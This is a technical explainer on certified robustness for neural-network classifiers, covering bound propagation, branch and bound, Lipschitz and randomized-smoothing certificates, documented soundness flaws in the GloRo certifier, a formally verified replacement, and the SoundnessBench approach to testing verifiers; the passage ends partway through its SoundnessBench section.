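# How well certified robustness guarantees for neural networks have held up

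## What a robustness certificate promises and how it is computed

Research on certified robustness aims to prove that a neural network's answer will not change when its input changes slightly. The networks studied are mostly classifiers, which take a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, compute a score for each possible class and answer with the class that scores highest. Biggio et al. (2013) and Szegedy et al. (2014) showed that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a classifier answer wrongly. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras et al. (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the alteration can be too small to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker.

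Researchers first responded with empirical defences, meaning training methods and input filters that they tested against the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that such tests can show only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example. A certificate is meant to be stronger. It is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that no input within a stated distance of a given one changes the network's answer, so a correct certificate also holds against attacks invented later. But published certificates are computed by programs that rely on a theorem and on rounded arithmetic, and an error in the program, the theorem or the rounding can make a certificate false.

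The literature mostly uses two measures for the distance stated in a certificate. The l∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l∞ limit of 0.1 allows an attacker to alter every pixel by up to a tenth of the scale. The l2 distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can produce the same distance as a small change to many. Cohen and colleagues note that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 (the full range of an 8-bit image), ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8. Figures in the two norms are not comparable. For example, changing all 784 coordinates of a 28 by 28 pixel image by 0.1 gives an l∞ distance of 0.1 but an l2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

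A threat model states the limits on what an attacker may change and know. The usual one is based on a ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes the standard version, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and every weight, does not alter the network, and may replace the input with any other point in the ball. The attacker's full knowledge does not weaken a certificate, because the guarantee covers every point in the ball, however the attacker chooses one.

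Formally, write F(x) for the class that the network gives to input x. A certificate at x with radius ε is the claim that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The margin is the score of the class predicted for the original input minus the score of a competing class. If the margin over every competitor stays above zero throughout the ball, the prediction cannot change. A method can therefore certify an input by finding the smallest margin in the ball, or a lower bound on it, and checking that it is positive. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the method can show this, and it is usually smaller than the true distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

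By definition, a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a network can be certified at x even if it is confidently wrong there. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this can happen even on inputs an attacker has already altered. Papers therefore report certified accuracy (sometimes called verified robust accuracy), which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the method issues a certificate at a given radius. Its counterpart, empirical robust accuracy, is the share that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried.

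The share of test inputs on which a model is both right and robust is usually too hard to compute exactly, but it lies between these two figures. Certified accuracy is usually lower than this share because methods fail to certify some robust inputs, and empirical robust accuracy is usually higher because attacks miss some adversarial examples. Occasionally the two figures are equal. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits with an l∞ limit of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test samples and proved robustness for all the rest. Readers can also use this ordering to check published results. If a deterministic method reports certified accuracy above empirical robust accuracy for the same model, test inputs, norm and radius, at least one certificate is wrong.

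### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network, here that its answer is constant on a ball. It may return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

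Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that runs an attack and returns "true" when the attack finds nothing is complete, as Szász and colleagues remark, because the attack cannot find an adversarial example where none exists. It is also unsound, because the attack may miss one that does exist. A certificate is false if some nearby input changes the network's answer, and a sound method never issues a false certificate.

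Verification that is both sound and complete takes a lot of computation. For ReLU networks, which most verification work focuses on, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore run under a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, settling some inputs and leaving others open. The verifier remains sound because it issues no certificate when a search is unfinished.

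A certificate is a claim that the model gives the same answer at every point in the ball, which holds far more points than anyone could test. Failed attacks therefore cannot prove the claim, however many there are. An attacker can refute it without examining the proof by finding a single point x′ within the certified radius, measured in the same norm, to which the same model gives a different answer. Such a counterexample does not show where the fault lies, which may be anywhere from the mathematics to rounding error.

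### Bound propagation

Most verifiers work through the network layer by layer. A layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. For each layer, bound propagation computes a range that contains every value the layer can produce when the network's input is in the ball. If the range for the final margin is entirely above zero, the verifier issues a certificate.

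The simplest ranges are intervals, but they can be too wide to prove a true property, even for a very small network. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and two neurons that compute the same thing, h1 = h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The output is h1 − h2, which is always 0, and the verifier has to prove that it stays above −0.05. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so each neuron lies in [0, 0.2]. To subtract one interval from the other, the verifier has to allow for the lowest h1 together with the highest h2, and the reverse, which gives [−0.2, 0.2]. This interval is sound because it contains 0, but it extends below −0.05, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

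*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes this as the dependency problem, which arises because intervals don't record that two quantities came from the same inputs. Richer shapes keep more of this information. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a network adds x to −x, where x is between 0 and 1. Intervals give [−1, 1] for the sum. A zonotope, a shape that expresses every value as a weighted sum of shared variables, records that the two terms are the same quantity with opposite signs, so it gives exactly 0.

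Even these shapes lose precision at the ReLU, because its graph has a bend. Suppose a neuron's input z has a range [l, u] that includes both negative and positive values. (Otherwise the neuron's output is either always 0 or always equal to z, and there is nothing to approximate.) CROWN, the method that *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends, encloses the bend between two straight lines. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower one is αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1 that the program may choose. Straight lines combine easily, so the verifier can work backwards from the output to get one linear function of the original inputs that never exceeds the true margin. The minimum of this function over a ball is easy to find.

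In the small network, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. With α = 0.5, the output is at least 0.5z − (0.5z + 0.1) = −0.1. This halves the error but still falls short of −0.05. No other choice of lines would help. The tightest convex shape around a single ReLU is the triangle bounded by the upper line, zero and z, and it also gives −0.1. This is because the relaxation treats the two neurons separately and lets them differ even though they cannot.

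### Branch and bound and mixed-integer solvers

Verifiers close this gap with branch and bound. The program picks a neuron whose input z may have either sign and splits the problem in two, one half with z ≥ 0 and the other with z < 0. In each half, that neuron's ReLU is a straight line, so it adds no approximation error. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) sets out the stopping rules. A subproblem is verified if its lower bound is above zero, and the property is verified once every subproblem is. If the program finds an input with a value below zero, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the program splits again. Once it has split every undecided ReLU, each remaining piece is a linear problem and the answer is exact.

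For the small network, splitting both neurons gives four cases. In two of them both neurons are on the same side, and the output is exactly 0. The other two are impossible because they require z to be negative for one neuron and non-negative for the other, and both receive the same z. A verifier that only propagates bounds does not detect this. In the case h1 = 0, h2 = z, it lets z run up to 0.2 and reports a lower limit of −0.2, so it cannot prove a true statement even after splitting every neuron. Wang and colleagues identify this weakness in earlier bound propagation methods, which could not make full use of the conditions that splitting adds. Their method attaches an adjustable multiplier to each condition and carries it through the calculation. In the impossible case above, a multiplier of 1 on "z is negative" cancels the −z in the output and raises the lower limit to 0, which is enough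 for the proof. They report speeds up to three orders of magnitude above branch and bound based on linear programming, and the verifier that won the 2021 international verifier competition used their method.

A different route hands the case analysis to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng and colleagues encode y = ReLU(z), for z between l and u, with one extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

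Setting a = 1 forces y = z and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the encoding is exact. A mixed-integer solver, a program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, searches the ball for an input that the network misclassifies. If it proves that there is none, the original input is certified. The team verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs this way, largely because most of the ReLUs had inputs whose sign was fixed over the whole ball and so needed no extra variable.

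The worst case is still exponential, since a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N sign patterns, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes. Much of the current work, including *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), is about choosing which neuron to split next. Completeness also depends on the ReLU being piecewise linear. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, splitting neurons tightens the bounds but never makes them exact, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Splitting the input region instead works with any function but becomes inefficient when the input has many dimensions, as images do. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) found it highly effective on small problems with few inputs.

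### Lipschitz certificates

Another kind of certificate takes less computation because it uses a Lipschitz constant instead of tracing the ball through the network. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker who can move the input by at most ε can reduce the margin by at most L·ε, so a margin greater than L·ε guarantees that the answer stays the same. With a margin of 2 and L = 4, the certified radius is 2/4 = 0.5.

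The L in this check is the constant of the margin. If 4 is instead the constant of the whole list of scores, measured in the l2 norm, two scores can move towards each other faster than the list as a whole moves. The theorem that Brau and colleagues state therefore requires an additional factor of √2 in the denominator, and the radius drops to about 0.35. If 4 is the constant of each class's score taken separately, the safe assumption is that the winning score falls at the maximum rate while its rival rises at the maximum rate. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses this as its basic check, which gives 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25. Each radius is valid for its own constant, but using the formula for one constant with the value of another can produce a radius twice as large as the theorem allows.

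L is hard to compute. The standard upper bound is the product of the constants of the network's layers. Under the l2 norm, the constant for a layer of weighted sums is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The constant for a ReLU is 1. In an ordinary network the product is very large, which makes the radii tiny, so researchers design or train networks to keep the product small. Leino and colleagues built the check into the network by adding an output that scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify. Their network reached 63% certified accuracy on handwritten digits at an l2 radius of 1.58. After training, the program can compute the bound once, and each certificate then takes a single run of the network.

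An overestimate of L only shrinks the certified radius, but an underestimate makes it too large. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) therefore call for a tight upper bound. They describe existing estimators as either scaling to large networks or being backed by a proof, with none doing both. Some published certifiers have used underestimates of L.

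### Randomized smoothing

Neither approach worked well on the large networks of 2019. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier, g, built from a network f of any structure. To classify an input x, g repeatedly adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the class that f gives most often. A small deliberate change to x has little effect on the result because the random noise is much larger, and Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how small the change must be to guarantee that g's answer stays the same.

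Let p be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy of x. Treat everything else as belonging to a single rival class, the worst case. Then g's answer is constant within the l2 radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

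The proof finds the worst possible choice of f. Suppose an attacker shifts x by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies too. Among all networks that give the winning class on a fraction p of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that network, the probability of the winning class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The class keeps its majority if this probability is above one half, which is true exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Since f could be this network, no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

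Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so it has to be estimated from samples. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to estimate its share. It then calculates the radius from a lower confidence limit on p rather than the observed share, and issues no certificate if that limit is one half or less. With their settings, the chance of returning an invalid radius for an input is at most 0.1%. A single false certificate among thousands is therefore consistent with the guarantee, but an error rate steadily above 0.1% is not. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence limit stays slightly below 1, so for σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9.

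The method was attractive because it worked at large scale. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, it certified 49% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 2.0 it certified 19%. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. These figures describe g, the majority vote, and don't measure how easily an attacker can fool f when it runs once without noise.

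### What a certificate depends on

A certificate protects a running system only if six things are right: the theorem, the algorithm, the code, the arithmetic, the deployment environment and the threat model. The theorem must be true, and it must be the right one for the quantity at hand, as the three readings of L = 4 illustrate. The algorithm must deliver what the theorem assumes. A Lipschitz certificate assumes an upper limit on L, but an iterative routine that stops early may return a number too low to be one. Smoothing assumes that the noisy copies are independent draws from the stated distribution. The code must implement the algorithm correctly, because a dropped sign or a bound attached to the wrong layer can make the program unsound without causing a visible error.

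Proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 instead of 1, though double precision gives the right answer. A verifier that ignores its own rounding can therefore report a margin slightly above zero when the true margin is slightly below. Zhou and colleagues, for example, guard against this by running their Lipschitz calculation in interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, so the result encloses the exact value, but the extra computation restricts the method to small networks.

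Careful rounding in the verifier does not account for rounding in the network itself. A network's scores depend on its deployment environment, meaning the hardware, libraries, number format and order of operations with which it runs. For example, in double precision with rounding towards minus infinity, adding 2^53, 1 and −2^53 in that order gives 0, while adding 1 last gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a mathematical function, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program, and they prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

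A certificate covers only the changes to an input that its threat model allows. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, and Cullen and colleagues note that certificates stated in the usual norms are unlikely to cover it. An attacker who can rotate the image therefore doesn't need to find a flaw in the proof.

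## Underestimated constants and faulty code in Lipschitz certifiers

A Lipschitz certifier divides the margin by a constant L, so if the program underestimates L, the certified radii are too large and some certificates may be false.

In a ReLU network with weight matrices M₁ to Mₙ, the first n − 1 layers contribute the product of their spectral norms to L. The last layer computes each class's score from one row of Mₙ, so the margin of class j over class i depends on the difference between two rows. An upper limit for that margin is therefore

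L = ‖row j − row i‖ · ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ · … · ‖M₁‖,

and the proof needs a number at least as large as the true norm for each layer.

In practice the product of the layer norms usually overestimates L, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. This slack can offset a norm estimate that is slightly too low, but the certifier does not measure the slack, so a guarantee that depends on it is unproven.

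### Approaching the norm from below and from above

Programs approximate the spectral norm of a large matrix M step by step. Leino and colleagues used power iteration for their GloRo ("globally robust") Nets. This method starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, which turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate at each step is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches v. The spectral norm is the largest such factor over all vectors, so the estimate never exceeds it and generally reaches it only in the limit.

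*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration for bounding a matrix's spectral norm. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm. After k steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and takes the square root of the result k times. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the final value is never below the true norm. It falls quickly towards the true norm as k grows, because each squaring increases the largest stretching factor relative to the others.

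The matrix M = diag(3, 1) triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3. Starting from v = (0.1, 1), power iteration computes Mv = (0.3, 1) and estimates the norm as √1.09/√1.01 = 1.04. Multiplying v repeatedly by MᵀM gives the next vectors, (0.9, 1) and (8.1, 1), which yield estimates of 2.14 and 2.98. Gram iteration's first estimate is √(9 + 1) = 3.162, and its next matrices, diag(9, 1) and diag(81, 1), give 3.009 and 3.0001.

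Now suppose that the margin between two classes is the first output of this layer, 3x₁, and that the input is (1, 0). The margin is 3 and the nearest input with a different answer is at distance 1, so no valid certificate can have a radius above 1. The two methods give these radii:

| Steps | Power iteration | Radius | Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 2.89 | 3.162 | 0.949 |
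| 1 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 3.009 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 1.007 | 3.0001 | 0.99998 |

Every radius from power iteration is too large. Even with the radius certified after two steps, an attacker can change the answer by moving the input 1.005, which is within that radius. The error is worse if power iteration starts from (0, 1), because the first coordinate stays at zero and the estimate stays at 1, although a random start makes this very unlikely.

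The Frobenius norm is an upper bound that needs no iteration, but it is too loose to use directly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that closed formulas of this kind overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all layers, these factors multiplied to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, enough to rule out every certificate.

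Leino and colleagues knew that their training procedure might not produce an upper bound. To save time, it ran only a few iterations of power iteration at each training step, starting from the previous step's vector. They considered this harmless as long as the final certificates used a true upper bound, and wrote that power iteration must run to convergence after training. But its estimate doesn't become an upper bound after any particular number of iterations, so the instruction doesn't establish how many are enough.

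The blog post *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (Prach, 2025) shows that power iteration can need many steps. The hard case is a diagonal matrix with one entry equal to 1 and the other d − 1 entries equal to 1 − δ. A typical starting vector lies almost entirely in the weaker directions, and each step shrinks them by only a factor of 1 − δ relative to the strongest one. Power iteration therefore needs about ln(d − 1)/(2δ) steps to halve its initial error of roughly δ. With d = 65,536 and δ = 0.001, that is about 5,500 steps.

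An error of 0.1% in one layer's norm has little effect, but errors multiply across layers. If each of 27 norms is 1% too low, their product is 24% too low and the certified radii are 31% too large. Prach calculated that for a 27-layer network with d = 65,536, guaranteeing the network's Lipschitz constant to within 10% takes at least 1,000 steps per layer, and guaranteeing it to within 1% takes at least 10,000. Simulations with random starting vectors agreed with these calculations.

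These figures come from matrices designed to be difficult. Prach suspects that training produces similar ones, because it optimises the network against power iteration's own estimates, and concludes that some published work may have overstated its networks' robustness. Prach does not test this on trained networks. As a partial fix, the post gives a formula for the largest possible error after k steps, given how much of the starting vector points in the strongest direction. For a random start, a program could use this formula to turn the estimate into an upper bound that holds with a stated probability.

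### Three flaws in the GloRo code

Besides the problem with power iteration, Leino and colleagues' published code contained ordinary programming errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three flaws that an attacker could exploit to obtain false certificates.

One error is in the power iteration. To keep the numbers in range, the program divides the vector by its length after each step, which rescales it to length 1. GloRo's code first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. With weights of normal size this makes no difference. But in a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, each step multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ then leaves a vector of length 0.09 instead of 1, and the next step shrinks it further. For this layer the code returned a constant of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6%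 too low.

Tobler and colleagues showed that the error can be made much larger. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on MNIST to 98.45% accuracy, without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so they barely affect the network's true Lipschitz constants. But the second-to-last layer's weights eventually became so small that GloRo's code computed tiny constants for the whole network. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified points in the 10,000-point test set.

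At least 8,682 certificates were false, and the attacks may have missed others. The reported figure was also implausible, because Leino and colleagues had measured 0% certified accuracy at this radius for an ordinarily trained network. A user who did not know that result would have had little reason to doubt the figure. Tobler and colleagues describe how an attacker could publish a model online, claim that it is robust, and have GloRo's certifier confirm the claim when a user checks it. They add that the attacker may only need to choose the model's initial weights, because the flaw can survive robust training. They demonstrated this on toy networks, using training data that left the weights unchanged.

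Another flaw is in the step that issues the certificate. GloRo adds an extra output, ⊥, which is meant to score highest whenever the network's answer might not be robust. Its score is the highest that any class other than the winner could reach within the radius. To leave out the winner, the code excludes every class whose score equals the winning score, which also removes any rival tied with the winner. If all the scores are equal, no rival is left, ⊥ gets a score of minus infinity, and the code certifies the input at every radius.

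An exact tie lies on a decision boundary, where the answer is not robust at any radius. Ties are presumably rare on ordinary test images, so this flaw is unlikely to have changed published accuracy figures. But an attacker who knows the weights can produce a tie by adjusting an input with gradient descent until every score is zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

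The remaining flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues built a network with one input and two weights, plus and minus 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest normal magnitude in single precision. The margin's true Lipschitz constant is 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but GloRo's code rounded it to 0. A constant of 0 implies that the margin never changes, so the code certified every output at every radius. An attacker can produce such weights by the same halving and doubling.

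Tobler and colleagues reported the two programming errors to the developers as issues 8 and 9 in GloRo's GitHub repository. Their paper does not mention a reply or a fix. OpenTrain, an index of research code, dates the repository's last change to 7 August 2025 but does not record what changed.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Even with these lines corrected, the certifier would still have relied on power iteration and rounded arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true when a routine finishes, and Dafny accepts the routine only if it can prove the statement for every permitted input.

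The new program uses Gram iteration to compute an upper bound on a matrix's spectral norm, and Dafny proves that the bound is valid. Another routine takes the network's scores, a radius and the constants for each pair of classes. Dafny proves that if this routine returns "true" and the constants are valid, then every input that produces those scores is robust at that radius. The routine no longer certifies tied scores, even at radius 0, because it requires the margin to be strictly greater than ε·L.

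The program computes with exact fractions, so no constant can round to zero. Most square roots are not fractions, so the program approximates them with Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. If the first guess is too high, no later one is too low, so the program can stop at any point with a valid upper bound. Repeated squaring also produces enormous numbers, so after each step the program divides the matrix by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm and cuts the entries to 16 decimal places. It then adds an upper limit on the resulting error to its bound. These allowances can make the result very loose for extreme networks. For the network with tiny weights, the program returned a constant of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is safe but far above the true value.

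The proof assumes some standard theorems, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm. It also assumes that Dafny and its compiler are correct. Neither assumption seems as risky as trusting an unverified certifier, since the theorems are in textbooks and many other programs have been built with the compiler.

On robustly trained networks, the new certifier certified almost as many test points as GloRo's code. At an l2 radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of MNIST test points, against 95.76% for GloRo's code on the same network. The differences were 0.05 percentage points on Fashion MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. Underestimated constants from power iteration can have inflated GloRo's results here by at most these differences. This is some evidence against Prach's concern, but it comes from only three fairly small networks that nobody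 had tampered with.

The main drawback was the time needed to compute the constants, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network, with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, whose inputs are about four times as large. The program computes them once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds.

Murray later removed most of this delay by multiplying the matrices in double precision and adding a proven limit on the rounding error. Using MMᵀ in place of MᵀM where it is smaller saved more time without changing the norm. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, this reduces the matrix from 3,072 rows and columns to 512. Computing the norms for the whole network took 19.5 seconds, and the results agreed with the exact computation to within 3.5 parts in 10¹¹ per layer. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program for writing and checking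 proofs, but the certifier itself is unverified Python code, so it could in principle still contain an error like the one in GloRo's code, although the part that computes in real arithmetic reproduces the Dafny program's reference outputs exactly.

The Dafny certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to each weighted sum. It cannot certify convolutional networks, which are much more accurate on photographs. Its specification also assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, but real networks round, and Murray has found floating-point counterexamples to its certificates.

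### Networks designed to have a constant of 1

Many later researchers constrain each layer's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, so the product across layers is also at most 1 and they avoid estimating a large constant after training. Brau and colleagues group these methods by whether the constraint is in the training loss, the formula for the weights or the optimiser. The risk of underestimating the constant depends on which type of constraint a network uses.

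A penalty in the training loss gives the weakest assurance. It pushes the weight matrices toward orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of every vector and so have norm 1. But training balances the penalty against accuracy and may not make the matrices exactly orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant still has to be measured.

Spectral normalisation, which belongs to the second group, divides each matrix by its estimated norm. If the estimate comes from power iteration, it can again be too small, and dividing by it then leaves a norm above 1. The software library deel-lip, made for Lipschitz networks, stops power iteration after 10 steps by default, according to its documentation page *deel.lip.normalizers module*. For its reshaped kernels, however, it then applies Björck orthogonalisation, which pushes all singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) towards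 1.

With the library's default setting, one Björck step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, which lies between −1 and 1 for every s from 0 to 2. Ignoring rounding, a single step therefore brings the matrix's norm to at most 1 as long as the power iteration estimate is at least half the true norm. Ten steps of power iteration may be enough here, even though they may be too few for a certificate that uses the estimate directly.

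Other formulas in this group involve no estimate. The AOL layer of Prach and Lampert (2022) divides column i of a matrix θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. For diag(3, 1), the divisors are 3 and 1, and the result is the identity matrix, which has norm 1. For other matrices, the norm of the result is at most 1. The Cayley transform produces an exactly orthogonal matrix from any square matrix of parameters but requires a matrix inversion. By contrast, the SOC layer uses the exponential of a matrix, an infinite series that the program has to cut off after a few terms, so its constant is only as accurate as the shortened series.

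Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, enforce the constraint in the optimiser. Their networks, which have up to two billion parameters, start with orthogonal weight matrices, and each training step multiplies a matrix by another orthogonal one, which is also a matrix exponential. Because the steps are small, they truncate the exponential's power series, keeping only I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps, where A is the update.

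The shortened series is not quite orthogonal. Where the exact update would only rotate a vector by an angle θ, this one also stretches it by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). At the largest update for which Hu and colleagues use this formula, the factor is about 1.0000002, so 10,000 such steps could in the worst case raise the layer's constant by 0.2%. To stop errors from building up, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every full pass through the training data. If training finishes with this reset, only rounding error remains in the final weights. Gram iteration with tracked rounding could then prove an upper bound close to the intended constant of 1.

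### Attention has no finite constant

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants requires every layer to have one. Dot-product attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, has no Lipschitz constant. Kim et al. (2021) proved this, as Brau and colleagues report. Attention takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, and each output is a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on products of tokens with one another. Changing one token therefore changes both the values being averaged and the weights, and the effect of the changed weights grows with the size of the tokens.

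Two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, are enough to show the problem. With all the layer's parameters set to 1, the first output is p·a + (1 − p)·b, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(a − b))). At a = 0 the two weights are equal, and the output changes with a at a rate of 1/2 + b²/4. This rate is 25.5 for b = 10 and 2,500.5 for b = 100. Since b can be arbitrarily large, the rate has no finite upper bound over all inputs.

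The rate is bounded if the tokens stay within a fixed range, but the certifier then has to prove that they do and use a constant that may be very large. Transformers usually control the size of their tokens with layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own spread. Brau and colleagues point out that this step can also amplify small changes without limit as the spread approaches zero.

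One response replaces the product of two tokens with the negative squared distance between their transformed versions. This version of attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bound worsens with sequence length. LipsFormer, a modified transformer, replaces the product with a scaled cosine similarity and layer normalisation with a step that only centres the tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they regard these designs as more useful for stable training than for certification.

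Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt. Their network combines neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some features one position horizontally or vertically and leaving the rest in place. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. They also proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The proof assumes circular padding, in which features that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. The result does not hold with zero padding.

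## Testing verifiers for false proofs

Verifiers that use bound propagation and branch and bound are large programs, and their errors are hard to notice. When a verifier reports that a property is false, it also outputs a counterexample that anyone can check by running it through the network, but when it reports "verified", it usually outputs nothing else. On easy problems, if a "verified" result is wrong, another tool soon finds a counterexample. On hard problems, the other tools run out of time and attacks find nothing, so nobody knows the correct answer or can tell an unsound verifier from an unusually good one.

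*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case from the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where research teams enter their verifiers on a common set of problems. The verifier Marabou reported every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers as verified, and no participant could find a counterexample to any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

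### Hiding counterexamples from attacks

SoundnessBench is a set of verification problems, some with known counterexamples because Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to misclassify particular inputs. For each network, they drew 20 random inputs, gave each a random label from two classes, and centred an l∞ ball of radius 0.2 or 0.5 on it. The balls do not overlap. In ten of the balls, they chose a counterexample near a corner by moving every coordinate of the centre up or down by 98% to 100% of the radius. The other ten balls have no planted counterexample, because if every ball had one, developers would know that any "verified" result on the benchmark was wrong.

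Most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. If the attack succeeds, the verifier never computes bounds, so the planted counterexamples have to be hard for the attack to find. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most reduces the margin and returns it to the ball whenever it leaves.

The training loss therefore has two parts. One pushes the network to misclassify the ten chosen points. The other is adversarial training, in which PGD searches each ball for inputs that the network misclassifies and the network learns to classify them correctly. The two parts conflict because correcting the network near a planted point tends to correct the planted point too.

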